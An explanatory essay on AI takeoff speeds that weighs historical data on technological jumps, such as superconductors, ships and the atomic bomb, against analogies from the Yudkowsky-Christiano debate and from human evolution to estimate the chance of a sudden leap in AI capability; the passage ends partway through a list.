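Superconductors are materials that lose all electrical resistance below a certain temperature. Physicists discovered the first, mercury, in 1911. It superconducts only below 4.2 kelvin (degrees above absolute zero). Over the following decades the record temperature rose by about 0.41 kelvin a year. A 1957 theory seemed to rule out superconductors much above 30 kelvin. In 1986 researchers found that a ceramic containing copper and oxygen, an unexpected kind of material, superconducted at about that limit. A related ceramic passed 90 kelvin the next year. The gain of about 60 kelvin was equal to about 146 years of progress at the old rate, close to AI Impacts' figure of 140.

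The 1986 discovery was the greater surprise to theorists, but it was only 26 years ahead of the temperature trend, and AI Impacts did not count it as robust. The large jump came once researchers started searching the new family of materials, and by 1988 they had reached about 125 kelvin.

### A ship 400 years early, or 11

The Great Eastern weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. It required no new scientific discovery, and as far as Grace can tell, it was built because its designer, Isambard Kingdom Brunel, thought it was a good idea. The ship never filled its cargo holds and lost money for years, until its owners sold it to a company that used it to lay the second transatlantic cable.

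AI Impacts had no long record of the world's largest ships, so it compared the Great Eastern with the Royal Navy's largest warships. This is a reasonable substitute, since the largest ship in the world three years earlier was only about 4% bigger than the largest of those warships. If warships were growing exponentially, the Great Eastern was about 400 years early. Since the increase was fivefold, this implies that ships were doubling in size about every 170 years.

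But the warships fit a hyperbola better. On a hyperbola, each doubling takes less time than the one before, and the curve approaches infinity at a definite date, which for these ships was in the late 1860s. Suppose that size is inversely proportional to the time left until that date. A ship built 15 years before the date at five times the predicted size is as big as the curve predicts for three years before the date, so it is 12 years early. No ship built at that time could be more than 15 years early, however large it was.

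Using the usual straight lines and exponentials, AI Impacts found that the Great Eastern was a jump of about 400 years in ship size. It also counted eleven jumps of ten years or more in warships' tonnage and six in their displacement. When it fitted a hyperbola instead, the Great Eastern's jump shrank to 11 years by one measure of size and 13 by another, and the warships' jumps disappeared.

The hyperbola fits the past better, but it would have been a very poor forecast. It predicted infinitely large ships in the 1860s, whereas by many measures nobody built a ship bigger than the Great Eastern for about forty years. So one of the ten clearest jumps in the collection is either enormous or barely worth counting, depending on which curve is used, and the data up to 1858 could not settle that choice.

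### Which measures jump

AI Impacts also sorted its measures by how closely they capture the purpose of an activity. A "feature" is something good to have that is not the main point, such as the size of a ship. The 16 measures of product features averaged 4.6 jumps each, while the other 22 averaged 0.7. The three measures that came closest to overall value, taking costs into account, had no jumps. But three is a very small sample, and the data were so poor that the researchers could easily have missed a jump.

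The Paris Gun is an example of a jump in one feature. Germany built it in the First World War to shell Paris from 75 miles away, and its shells reached an altitude of about 42 kilometres. But it fired small shells inaccurately and wore out its barrels quickly. *MIRI conversations technology forecasting and gradualism*, a summary of a 2021 discussion among AI researchers, observes that it was much easier to build a gun that excelled on a fairly unimportant measure than one that transformed warfare. Grace suggests such a gun may have been feasible for some time before anyone thought it worth building.

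Several famous inventions produced no clear jump. US deaths from syphilis fell fastest slightly before penicillin could have been widely used. Penicillin seems to have been hardly more effective against it than the previous drug, though much less unpleasant to take. Whitney's cotton gin was probably 10 to 25 years ahead of its trend, but the records are too uncertain to count this as a robust jump. After the printing press was invented, the number of books doubled every 43 years instead of every 104, but there was no clear jump.

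Grace found at least one sharp change in the rate of progress in 15 of 38 trends, and in 14 of those 15, such a change coincided with a jump. After the jump of 1987, for example, the record temperature for superconductors rose by 5.7 kelvin a year, about 14 times as fast as before. If the connection is real, a jump is a sign that more fast progress is coming. Grace made this count quickly and recommends checking it before relying on it.

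### Why 32% is not a base rate

Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32%, had at least one large and robust jump. The researchers investigated these inventions because someone thought they looked abrupt, so the share is probably lower among technologies chosen at random. AI Impacts calls its figure a "loose upper bound".

They also chose most of the measures after they knew what each invention was good at. The 1858 cable was 2,085 years ahead of trend for a 140-character message. But a ship was still faster for messages of more than about 1,400 words, so the cable made no progress on that measure. Choosing measures that show inventions at their best will turn up more jumps than choosing measures beforehand.

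Other errors would make jumps look rarer than they are. AI Impacts examined some trends for only part of their history and may have missed jumps outside that period. Grace also reports finding many jumps where the team wasn't particularly looking for them, and came to think that large jumps were more common than expected, "though still not that common".

### Fifty technologies from a list

The forecaster Nuño Sempere tried to avoid the selection problem by starting from a list that other people had made for other purposes. Sempere took 50 technologies from Wikipedia's articles on the history of technology, including condoms, roller coasters and candle making, and read enough about each to judge whether it had ever improved in a jump. Sempere judged that 19 had, 13 might have and 18 probably had not. Twelve of the 50 (24%), including one of the 13 uncertain cases, seemed to have made a big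 jump.

This sample is more representative than AI Impacts' collection, but the judgements are much looser, because Sempere mostly relied on encyclopedia articles and did not measure departures from a trend. Aviation counts as a big jump because of the Wright brothers, although their first flights barely improved on gliders. The transistor is the one big "maybe", because of the type invented in 1959 that later made integrated circuits possible. Yet the amount of computing a dollar could buy kept growing at almost the same rate after that invention.

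Sempere guessed that about a third of the twelve would count as large and robust under closer study, which leaves about 4 in 50, or 8%. One small check on this guess is that AI Impacts had already studied eight of the 50 technologies and found large, robust jumps in three. But Sempere thinks that requiring robustness excludes some real jumps that are poorly recorded, such as the fall in book prices after printing, so 8% may be too low.

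### From a whole history to one moment

The 32% and 8% rates cover jumps at any point in a technology's history, which can last for centuries. The takeoff debate is only about a jump around human level.

AI Impacts' figures give very different chances of a jump at human level depending on whether that point is picked by date or by level of ability. On average, its trends had 0.001 large, robust jumps per year, or about a 1% chance in any given decade. Sempere's estimates also work out at about 0.1% a year. But human level is a level of ability, and a single jump passes through many levels. The Pyramid of Djoser, for example, was the first building to exceed every height between 13 and 62.5 metres. On average, 14% of all the progress in AI Impacts' trends came from large, robust jumps, so a level picked at random had about a 14% chance of falling inside one.

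The 14% figure fits the question about AI better, but it still comes from trends that people picked because they looked abrupt. It also excludes jumps of less than a hundred years' progress, and in a field that moves as fast as AI, a much smaller jump could matter a great deal.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who took part in the 2021 discussion, thought 24% was a reasonable estimate of the chance of a big jump at some point in a field's history. He put the chance of one in AI around human level at 5% or lower, leaving aside the possibility that his whole way of reasoning was wrong. His estimate was lower partly because it covered a single moment rather than a whole history. He also argued that people had worked on AI for about 60 years, with a lot of effort going into powerful systems, so they had probably already found most of the easy large gains. AI Impacts' data neither support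 nor refute this argument, because Grace lists the effect of effort on jumps among the questions the project did not answer.

Shah added that nobody could point to a specific cause of a future jump in AI, whereas he thought physicists could have predicted the jumps in nuclear weapons and spaceflight, though he admitted that this might be hindsight. Finally, the jump under discussion was far larger than most of Sempere's big ones, since it would take AI from having little effect on the world to being able to destroy it. He thought milder breaks were more likely, such as world output doubling in one year before it had ever doubled in four.

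### Whether the exceptions are what matters

A low average rate of jumps is not very reassuring if the few technologies that jump are also the ones with the greatest effects. Yudkowsky makes a similar argument in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, objecting that gradualists point to smooth trend lines and then expect smoothness in the abilities people care about, although nobody knows how the two are related. A critic of Sempere's count similarly asked whether progress in ships looked continuous to the Aztecs.

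Christiano replied that he was willing to predict gradual progress on the important measures too, including the jobs AI does, the money people pay for it and any existing benchmark. He said Yudkowsky should name better measures if he thought these were the wrong ones. AI Impacts' results give Christiano some support, since jumps were most common in features of secondary importance and several celebrated inventions produced no jump. But the atomic bomb was a very large jump and one of the most consequential inventions of its century.

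Alexander compares the history of technology to a plateau that has sloped gently for a thousand miles. He argues that even a traveller who has met three cliffs along the way would need quite a lot of evidence to conclude that a cliff bigger than any of them lies one mile ahead.

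## Can reasoning about bombs and aircraft settle the question for AI?

Alexander's traveller can judge the next mile from the last thousand because they belong to the same landscape. It is less clear that explosives, aircraft and bridges belong to the same landscape as AI. The argument that they do not has four steps:

1. How abruptly a technology arrives depends on how it works.
2. Fission and flight work in different ways. A chain reaction above its threshold keeps multiplying, while extra lift does not produce more lift.
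3. Nobody has shown that intelligence has a counterpart to either.
4. So neither the bomb nor the aeroplane shows whether AI will arrive in a jump.

This argument favours neither side, because it rules out using the bomb as evidence for a jump or the aeroplane as evidence for steady progress. Intelligence could still have a threshold of its own. Self-improvement is the usual candidate for a chain reaction in AI, but researchers can't learn how strong it is by studying nuclear reactions.

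The first step is only partly true. The Great Eastern was five times the size of earlier ships because Brunel wanted it to be, not because iron or steam required it. Money, effort and the search for ideas also shape progress. If they work in AI research much as they do elsewhere, the history of technology is some evidence about AI.

People who accept the aeroplane as a guide and agree on the facts about aviation can still disagree about which event in AI corresponds to the first flight. Yudkowsky compares the first flight to the arrival of AGI. Cotra, explaining Christiano's view in the 2021 debate, compared it to AlexNet, the image-recognition network that set off the boom in neural networks in 2012. On her comparison, AI has already had its feeble prototype and is now in its decades of steady improvement.

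### A superbomb foretold in 1800

*MIRI conversations technology forecasting and gradualism* summarises the discussion in which Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute gave the argument's best-known example. He imagines an alien telling someone in 1800 that totally new physics will one day let people build bombs that can level cities. He then asks how likely it is that such a bomb would also ignite the atmosphere or destroy the Earth in some other way.

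Bensinger answered that this depends on the reactions inside the bomb, so the history of boat and building sizes is "a negligible input". He thought no one in 1800 could have been confident either way, but that even rough, very uncertain reasoning about physics would have been far more useful than the whole record of steam engines and telescopes.

He reasoned about AI in the same way. If AI becomes competent at scientific reasoning within a year, he thought, people should estimate the effects from what they know about scientific reasoning, and the average impact of new inventions would hardly matter.

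Shah replied that the record of past technologies is still the right place to start. If one technology in twenty made a sudden leap in something people care about, someone in 1800 should give about a 5% chance that the bomb would destroy the world, and change that figure as details come in. "Totally new physics" would be an important detail, and Shah agreed that it would make past technologies harder to use as a guide. For AI he also started from about 5% and had found no detail that should move him far from it.

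Shah illustrated this with a random sentence generator that produces the claim "Alice has a fake skeleton hidden inside her home". Someone who knows nothing about Alice can reasonably put the chance below 10%, because few people own such a thing. Learning that she loves Halloween should raise that estimate a little, and learning that she runs a haunted house every year should raise it a lot. Other people's homes have no influence on what is in Alice's, but they are the only evidence available at the start. Shah thought knowledge about AI was still at roughly that early stage.

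This is a good defence of having a starting figure, but it doesn't show that the figure should be 5%. The surveys of past technologies gave figures from about 1% to 14%, depending on how the forecaster frames the question.

Shah also noticed that the alien would not mention totally new physics unless there were some. Without that message, a sensible person in 1800 would have expected bombs to get gradually bigger. Nobody has given AI researchers a comparable message, so the example assumes what is in dispute about AI.

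Bensinger answered that he was reasoning from human beings, who can do biochemistry and particle physics although their ancestors never needed either, and was not assuming an unknown ingredient. He accepted that the comparison with 1800 would fail if existing AI systems were scaled-down versions of human minds. Shah agreed that history would count for little if AGI required something like new physics. He guessed it didn't, because he saw no reason to think the brain was a different kind of thing from a neural network.

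By the end, Bensinger and Shah agreed on much of how to use history but still disagreed about how AI works. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) argues that disputes over whether AI will transform society rest more on beliefs about technological change than on technical facts. This only partly fits their debate, which began with such beliefs but ended in disagreement over a technical question about neural networks.

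### What history could still teach

Richard Ngo, another AI researcher in the discussion, thought that Bensinger underrated historical examples. He listed three things they could reveal:

- **Similarities between fields.** Ngo found Bensinger's objection fairly compelling here, but he noted that some laws, such as those of statistics, hold in many fields.
- **How progress happens.** If great leaps of insight are rare, AGI is more likely to come by a route that doesn't need one.
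- **How people misjudge technology.** If people usually exaggerate the difference between new technologies and old ones, forecasters of AI may be doing so too.

Bensinger replied that the rarity of great insights might help predict which route people would take to a superbomb, but not how powerful the bomb would be by either route. He also doubted that correcting for bias would help much, because a forecaster who thinks of one bias can usually think of another in the opposite direction. He thought the forecaster would do better to spend the time on physics.

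His reply about insight is right about the power of the finished bomb, but the takeoff debate is also about how the technology develops. If AGI requires many small insights, there will probably be many intermediate systems, and even an enormously powerful technology could arrive gradually. The bomb had no weak predecessors because of critical mass. Ngo's second point therefore holds unless something in AI similarly rules out weak versions.

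The researcher Carl Shulman made the point more strongly, arguing that thousands or millions of people have searched for better technologies, including better computer programs, and have rarely found a single idea that accounts for a huge share of the progress. He expected AI to accelerate wildly once it could help to improve itself, but said that for one new algorithm to bring an unprecedented jump at exactly the same time would be a "separate, additional miracle". Cotra added that comparing AI with bridges requires only that people try hard to improve both, not that the two be deeply similar.

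The atomic bomb shows a gap in this reasoning. Armies had badly wanted better explosives for centuries, but all the effort had gone into chemistry, which could not lead to fission. A crowded field has probably found most of the large gains that its existing methods can reach, but it may have missed gains that require different methods.

### What the Sun proved

The Sun offered a clue to the new physics behind nuclear explosives well before 1938. One reader of the 2021 discussion imagined two physicists in 1870 arguing about how explosives would improve. The first expects small steps, as in the past. The second points out that no known process could have powered the Sun for as long as the Earth seems to have existed.

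Modern figures show how strong this argument is. The Sun radiates about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts and has a mass of about 2 × 10³⁰ kilograms. If it were made of petrol and had unlimited oxygen, it would burn out in about 7,300 years. Lord Kelvin, the leading physicist of the period, considered a better source, the energy that gas releases as it contracts under its own gravity. This is roughly GM²/R for a body of mass M and radius R, where G is the gravitational constant. For the Sun, it comes to about 3.8 × 10⁴¹ joules, enough for around 30 million years. The Earth is about 4.5 billion years old, so the Sun must have another, far larger source of energy.

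But the proof needed both numbers, and in 1870 only Kelvin's was available. Geologists believed the Earth was much older than his limit, and Kelvin concluded that they were wrong. Physicists settled the matter in the twentieth century by dating rocks from their radioactivity, but by then they had already learned from radioactivity that atoms contain enormous amounts of energy.

To prove in the same way that AI needs a new ingredient, someone would have to establish a limit on what present methods can ever achieve, then point to something that exceeds it. Human intelligence might exceed such a limit, but no one has established one.

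The most promising candidate is the speed at which people learn. *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* points out that a teenager learns to drive in less than 100 hours. Waymo's driverless cars had logged at least ten thousand times as many hours and were still working up to driving on motorways and in snow. But this comparison shows how well certain systems have done so far, whereas Kelvin calculated the most energy that gravity could ever supply. Nobody can calculate how good a driver present methods could eventually produce. The comparison also leaves out the teenager's many years of seeing and moving, and a brain that evolution may have shaped for fast learning.

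Even a complete proof that AI can far exceed human level would not show that a jump was coming. Physicists could tell from the Sun that matter holds a vast store of energy, but the Sun releases it slowly, at about 0.0002 watts per kilogram, several thousand times less than a resting human body. They had no reason to think that anyone could release that energy in a microsecond until they learned that fission gives off spare neutrons.

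The imagined physicist also argues that it would be a strange coincidence if a new source of energy were about as strong as the best chemical explosive. The same argument could apply to a new ingredient in AI. But many new technologies start out worse than the old ones, and few people notice them until they have caught up. A forecaster who expects a jump needs a reason to think that AI with the new ingredient could not start out weak.

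### Reference class tennis

A reference class is the group of past cases to which a forecaster compares a new one. Psychologists have found good evidence that such comparisons help with everyday predictions. *Inside Outside View* describes an experiment in which students who pictured in detail how they would do their Christmas shopping expected to finish more than a week before Christmas, while students who simply gave a date expected to finish four days before. Both groups finished three days before. In another study, people finished a task one day before the deadline on average, which was also when they said they had finished similar tasks.

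Hanson concludes that people who forecast the distant future should look for similar cases rather than picture what will happen. Yudkowsky accepts this method for Christmas shopping, where a dozen past cases resemble the new one as closely as they resemble each other. For forecasts twenty years ahead, he thinks there may be a hundred possible reference classes, and the choice of class determines the forecast. Defenders of the method reply by pointing to predictions that shortages of coal or food would end economic growth. Anyone who ignored the details and looked at other twenty-year periods since 1800 would have correctly forecast that growth would continue. But that forecaster could compare many earlier periods of the same economy, while there are no earlier arrivals of AGI to compare.

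Trading such comparisons back and forth is called "reference class tennis." In Alexander's example, from *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, one player says that AI will be slow because it is an economic change like the Industrial Revolution. The other says that it will be fast because it is an evolutionary step like the one from chimpanzees to humans. The players go on to compare AI to computers and nuclear bombs. By the end, one is arguing that AI will be slow because its metal case makes it like a turtle, and the other that it will be fast because it is dangerous like a tiger.

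In the actual debate, Yudkowsky and Christiano choose better examples, but each still has favourites. Yudkowsky often cites nuclear weapons, the Wright brothers, Bitcoin and AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players. Christiano prefers the Agricultural and Industrial Revolutions, ships, chess programs and world output.

Fitting a curve to the whole of history still requires choosing which kind of curve to use. Fisher and Severini recount that in 1909 the historian Henry Adams extrapolated from the growth of coal production and predicted that the rate of technological progress would become practically infinite by 2025. The forecaster Theodore Modis prefers S-curves, which level off. In 2005 he fitted one to the spread of the internet and got a ceiling of about 72% of people, though he did not offer this as a firm prediction. About 92% of Americans now use the internet.

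### When an analogy changes the odds

Probability theory gives a test for whether a comparison is worth anything. By Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating beliefs on evidence,

new odds = old odds × P(evidence if AI will jump) / P(evidence if it will not).

The fraction is the likelihood ratio. If the evidence was equally likely either way, the ratio is one and the odds stay the same.

Bensinger asked people to picture two universes, one with an undiscovered algorithm that can reason as well as a human scientist without needing much computing power, and one without. He saw no reason why explosives or bridges should have improved more abruptly in the first. Uranium behaves the same way in both, so the atomic bomb was equally likely to be a jump in either. The likelihood ratio is therefore one, and learning that the bomb was a jump leaves Shah's 5%, or odds of 1 to 19, unchanged.

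Finding a good analogy is uninformative. Suppose that only 8% of technologies have made a large jump. Someone who looks through 50 of them has a better than 98% chance of finding at least one that did, whatever AI is going to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) describes the presentation of arguments from analogy as "always partisan", since supporters stress the similarities and critics stress the differences.

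The ratio can differ from one if something affects both AI and the older technology. Philosophers of physics have studied this using the case of black holes. Theory predicts that black holes give off a faint glow called Hawking radiation, which nobody has observed. Physicists have instead looked for the same effect in fluids from which sound cannot escape, much as light cannot escape from a black hole. In *Hawking Radiation and Analogue Experiments* (2016), Dardashti, Hartmann and colleagues prove that finding the effect in a fluid makes Hawking radiation more probable if the models of both systems depend on a common assumption. According to *What is so special about analogue simulations?* (2022), even a slight dependence on that assumption is enough for the fluid result to provide some support for Hawking radiation.

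*What we cannot learn from analogue experiments* (2018) objects that this reasoning is circular, because it assumes the connection between the fluid and the black hole that is in doubt. The objection matters for AI too, because history is evidence about AI to the extent that the same forces shape both, and examples from other fields cannot prove that those forces act on AI.

A made-up example shows how much history could contribute. Suppose there is an even chance that research in general tends to advance in large leaps. If it does, AI has a 10% chance of a jump, and if it doesn't, AI has a 2% chance. The overall chance is 6%. Now suppose a survey of past technologies finds mostly smooth progress, a result four times as likely if research has no such tendency. The chance that the tendency exists falls from 50% to 20%, and the chance of a jump in AI falls from 6% to 3.6%. Even a thousand more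 examples of smooth progress could not lower it below 2%, the chance of a jump if the tendency doesn't exist. Dardashti and colleagues find the same effect, which they call saturation, in their model. Under plausible assumptions, even a huge variety of fluid experiments could not establish Hawking radiation conclusively.

They also prove that scientists learn less about black holes from experiments on a fluid when they were already confident about the fluid's physics. The bomb is weaker evidence about technology in general for a similar reason. Nuclear energy and critical mass explain its jump in explosive power so well that a general tendency toward sudden jumps has little left to explain.

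The philosopher John Norton, in *The Material Theory of Induction*, reaches a similar conclusion without using probabilities. He argues that an analogy is only as good as the fact that connects the two cases. On the dark part of the Moon, Galileo saw points of light that grew and joined the sunlit part, as mountaintops on Earth catch the sun before the valleys. He inferred that the Moon had mountains up to four miles high. He was right because sunlight casts shadows in the same way in both places. Resemblance without such a fact can mislead, since the Moon's dark plains look like seas but contain no water. Neither side in the takeoff debate has a fact like Galileo's that connects AI to fission or flight.

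Observations of AI itself can modestly shift the odds. In 2021 Christiano gave a one-in-three chance that AI would prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, before world output was growing by a sustained 7% a year. Yudkowsky expected no such growth before AI ended the world. He put the chance of a proof before the end at about 40% if the end was only five years away, and about 65% if it took longer. On these odds, a proof that comes before such growth would favour Yudkowsky's view by a factor of between 1.2 and 2. That is weak evidence, and it concerns the economy more than jumps in ability, but the two men did give different odds on it in advance.

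### What analogies are good for

A single example can prove that something is possible. The bomb shows that important technologies can jump, and the aeroplane shows that they can cross a physical threshold without jumping.

Analogies can also suggest what to test. In 1934 the pharmacologist Otto Schaumann gave a synthetic drug to mice and saw their tails curve into an S, which he had seen only with morphine. He guessed that the drug would also relieve pain, and trials on animals and then people showed that it did.

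Bombs and aircraft suggest several ideas to test in AI. Fission releases far more energy than chemical reactions, so researchers could look for an undiscovered AI method that is far better than existing ones. Based on the idea of critical mass, they could measure whether each improvement in AI leads to more than one further improvement. They could also look for jobs that resemble the first Atlantic flight, in that AI cannot take them over until it can do every part of them, since years of gradual progress could then show up all at once.

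Comparisons can also expose hidden assumptions. Even if Yudkowsky and Christiano agreed on every fact about the Wright brothers, asking what in AI corresponds to the first flight could reveal that they disagree about whether AI has already reached that point.

Individual historical examples can do almost nothing to settle the question, especially those picked because people already knew how they turned out. Broad surveys of history are more useful, and give a reasonable starting estimate of somewhere between a few per cent and the low teens for the chance of a large jump around human level. Someone who knew nothing else about AI should use a figure in that range, but strong evidence about how AI works should override it. Bensinger said he could understand someone who gave a sudden takeoff a 25% chance and thought Yudkowsky's confidence, which he put at around 90%, was absurd. He could not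 see how anyone got down to 5% merely from the general efficiency of AI research. The historical record is too loosely connected to AI to justify 90% or to make 25% unreasonable.

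## What does the rise of human intelligence show?

Human evolution is a closer comparison for AI than bombs or aircraft, because it involved an increase in intelligence itself. Chimpanzees use sticks and stones as tools, while people have walked on the Moon. Yet the two species share a fairly recent ancestor, and their brains have much the same structure. Yudkowsky has used this contrast since 2008 to argue that a modest improvement in a mind can bring an enormous gain in power.

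### Brains, tools and dates

Humans and chimpanzees both descend from an ape that lived some 6 million years ago according to *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills*, or about 7 million according to Alexander in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. Chimpanzees have also evolved since then, but they are still a reasonable stand-in for the common ancestor because the earliest known members of the human line had brains of about chimpanzee size, a little under 400 cubic centimetres.

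Brains grew little for the next few million years. *Australopithecus*, a relative that walked upright about 3 million years ago, had a brain of roughly 450 cubic centimetres. *Homo erectus*, which appeared almost 2 million years ago, averaged about 900, and people today average about 1,350. People also have roughly three times as many neurons as chimpanzees, an estimated 86 billion compared with 28 billion. But the number of neurons alone is a poor guide to intelligence. African elephants have about 257 billion, nearly all of them in the cerebellum, a region that helps to control movement.

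Brain size itself did not jump. It tripled over almost 3 million years, which works out at about a thousandth of one per cent per generation. The dates of the main human achievements are much more uneven:

| Development | Approximate date | What is uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Stone tools | 2.6 to 3.3 million years ago | The oldest date comes from a single site in Kenya |
| Control of fire | 400,000 to 1 million years ago | Some early traces may come from natural fires |
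| *Homo sapiens* | 300,000 years ago | Researchers disagree about which fossils to include |
| Language | Under 100,000 to over 1 million years ago | Speech leaves no fossils |
| Farming | 12,000 years ago | Little |
| Writing | 5,000 years ago | Little |
| Modern science | 400 years ago | The definition of science |

Human brains had reached roughly their present size by the time *Homo sapiens* appeared. Farming began in the last 0.2% of the time since the human lineage split from chimpanzees. Human power therefore grew most dramatically long after brains had stopped growing.

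### The argument for a threshold

Yudkowsky thinks natural selection turned an ape into a human by spreading fairly few new gene variants. Yet people can do sciences that their ancestors never needed, as Bensinger also noted. In his debate with Christiano, Yudkowsky infers that a small change to a brain like a chimpanzee's can bring competence in many such fields at once. If the abilities came separately, some animals should have a fraction of them, but no ape can drive a car even at ten times a human driver's accident rate.

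Alexander points out that the number of neurons roughly quadruples from rhesus monkeys to chimpanzees, with little effect on the world, and roughly quadruples again from chimpanzees to humans, who took over the planet. The usual counts are about 6.4, 28 and 86 billion, so the first increase is the larger one. By analogy, AI developers might repeatedly make their models a hundred times larger with modest results, then do it once more and get a system that could conquer the world.

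In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky attributes most of the difference between people and chimpanzees to better algorithms, meaning better ways of processing information, rather than to larger brains. Organs can change size quickly under strong selection, so if a scaled-up *Australopithecus* brain had been enough to make a human, evolution would probably have produced one much sooner.

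He concludes from the growth of the human brain that better algorithms must have made extra neurons more valuable. The brain uses about 20% of the body's energy, so if better algorithms had only allowed it to do the same work with fewer neurons, natural selection would have shrunk it. He also sees no sign that progress became harder, since the step from *Homo erectus* to modern people didn't take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. This is good evidence that further increases in intelligence remained valuable. It is weaker evidence of a threshold, because steady benefits could also produce gradual growth.

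Comparing the timescales of evolution and AI research gives no firm answer either. Alexander compares the 500 million years since complex animals appeared with the history of AI since 1955. On that scale, the seven million years it took to go from chimpanzee level to human level would correspond to about one year of AI research. He calls the comparison forced, and the result depends heavily on the starting point. Starting with the first primates, around 65 million years ago, gives nearly eight years.

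### What natural selection rewarded

Christiano accepts that human power grew abruptly, but he attributes this to what natural selection rewarded. How many surviving offspring a chimpanzee leaves depends on such things as finding food and handling rivals, and hardly at all on designing technology or doing science. Selection could therefore fail to favor simple changes that would have made chimpanzees much better at technology and science for millions of years. Once those abilities began to matter for survival, selection could improve them quickly.

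Two features of evolution make such neglect likely. Natural selection can't favour a skill for its future usefulness to distant descendants. It also acts mainly on individuals, while much of the benefit of human intelligence goes to groups. Someone who passes on a useful discovery may gain almost nothing, even if it greatly benefits later generations.

AI developers, by contrast, want their systems to be useful. If an easy change would make a system much better at engineering, they have good reason to make it immediately. Christiano therefore expects usefulness to grow fairly steadily, even if abilities that nobody is trying to improve sometimes jump.

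Alexander compares evolution to a company that designs brilliant products for years but has no sales department. When the chief executive sets one up, sales go from almost nothing to millions overnight. The company had an overhang, meaning unused potential that a small change could suddenly release. A chief executive who cared about profit would not have let it build up.

Christiano adds that the probability of his explanation limits how far the human case should change anyone's mind. Suppose his explanation has a 50% chance of being right, and that if it is right, humans would have risen abruptly even without a threshold in intelligence. The abrupt rise then had at least a 50% chance of happening without a threshold, and at most a 100% chance with one. By Bayes' theorem, the abrupt rise can at most double the odds of a threshold, which would raise a starting probability of 5% to about 9.5%.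 Yudkowsky replies that theories made to explain away a few awkward facts often deserve a low probability. If Christiano's explanation had only a 10% chance of being right, the same calculation would let the probability of a threshold increase from 5% to at most about 34%.

*My Thoughts on Takeoff Speeds* raises a different objection. Natural selection works in small steps, as does gradient descent, the usual method of training AI, which repeatedly adjusts a network's internal numbers to reduce its errors. If evolution's small steps reached a point where a slight change greatly increased intelligence, AI training might reach one too. The essay considers this weak but positive evidence for a jump. A reader replies that natural selection began to reward general intelligence only late in its history, and that intelligence could then have risen smoothly, though fast by evolutionary standards.

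### Useful or general

Yudkowsky thinks Christiano has misunderstood why chimpanzees accomplish so little. Building a nuclear power station requires physics, chemistry and metallurgy, and natural selection could hardly have prepared an animal for each separately. People can build one with brains that evolved for chipping flint, carrying water and outwitting one another. In Yudkowsky's view, chimpanzees accomplish little because they lack this general intelligence, and making them slightly more useful would not have enabled them to build even an inferior nuclear power station.

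This answer is compatible with much of what Christiano says, because natural selection might have neglected general intelligence for millions of years even if general intelligence also has a threshold. Yudkowsky concedes that generality could grow along a different curve when people deliberately select for it. In 2021 he described the language model GPT-3 and the game-playing program MuZero as having a "weirdly shallow kind of generality", which covered many tasks but was less deep than a chimpanzee's. He thought developers might still find the deeper kind suddenly. He accused Christiano of arguing from ignorance, because showing that AI development differs from evolution does not show that AI development will be smooth.

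Christiano expects that if generality is so valuable, developers will give up some speed or accept higher costs to make their systems general. Generality should then appear early, in systems that are still weaker than people in other ways. Yudkowsky finds this "very plausibly true" but doubts that such systems would stay weak for long, since their developers could soon run them with a hundred times as much computing power. Much of their disagreement is therefore about how long AI would remain general but weak. The fossil record can't settle this, partly because nobody knows when human ancestors became general in Yudkowsky's sense.

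Christiano largely persuaded Alexander, who concluded that people should not rely too heavily on the comparison with chimpanzees. Alexander also noticed that Yudkowsky kept returning to the comparison while urging people to reason about how AI works instead of using analogies.

### Ngo's two questions

Christiano's reply depends on claims about both animals and AI developers. In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, Ngo restates these claims and estimates how likely each is to be true. He gives a 50% chance that simple changes would have made chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture, and a 30% chance that people will continually pursue every simple but powerful change to their AI systems.

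If the questions were independent, the chance that both answers are yes would be only 15%. Yet Ngo says that writing the essay moved him only slightly towards expecting a very fast takeoff. He thinks that both questions are hard to make precise and that the argument covers only a small part of the evidence about takeoff.

Ngo thinks chimpanzees have fairly good general skills, such as memory, and fairly good social skills, such as recognising faces. What they seriously lack are cultural skills, meaning language, imitation and teaching. He considers three main explanations:

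| Why chimpanzees lack advanced cultural skills | Ngo's probability | What it suggests about AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cultural skills are of little use without better general and social skills | 40% | Some gains could be abrupt |
| Natural selection does not directly favour cultural skills | 45% | Christiano's reply may be right |
| Cultural skills are too complex to evolve without better general and social skills | 15% | Some gains could be abrupt |

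Simulations of how skills pass from person to person support the idea that culture suddenly becomes more useful. Suppose each learner has a 90% chance of copying a skill correctly and then passes it on to one other person. On average, about ten people will have the skill before someone gets it wrong. With 95% accuracy the number is 20, and with 99% it is 100. The same formula, 1/(1 − k), gives the size of a neutron chain below critical mass, with copying accuracy here taking the place of k. If people teach more than one learner, there can also be a true threshold. A skill can spread if each person who has it successfully teaches more than one other on average, and it tends to die out if they teach fewer than one.

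But some skills are much easier to copy than others. As copying became more accurate, each skill could cross its threshold at a different time, so total knowledge might still grow smoothly.

Language shows why natural selection might not favour cultural skills. A speaker gains little if nobody else can understand, and a listener has to worry about lies. Ngo finds this explanation incomplete, because animals have evolved other kinds of cooperation despite similar problems, often starting among relatives. But he finds it plausible that a few thousand years of strong selective breeding could give chimpanzees useful cultural skills. If so, chimpanzees could have evolved those skills, but natural selection had not favoured them.

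Ngo is more doubtful about the developers. Researchers largely dismissed neural networks, which later became the basis of modern AI, after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a 1969 book about the limits of simple networks. Ngo suspects that people who had never seen cultural learning would not have predicted how much it could do for chimpanzees. AI researchers have humans as an example, but they still don't understand well how human intelligence works.

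Other fields also miss good ideas, and AI Impacts found that their late discoveries seldom cause large jumps. Ngo argues that AI differs because training produces most of a system's detailed design, which has three consequences:

- **Delays can make ideas more powerful.** If a new idea helps developers make better use of computing power, it will have a larger effect when they have more of it. If computing power can instead substitute for ideas, its steady growth will smooth progress out.
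- **Developers may overlook important ideas.** They don't understand the details of their networks as well as engineers usually understand their machines.
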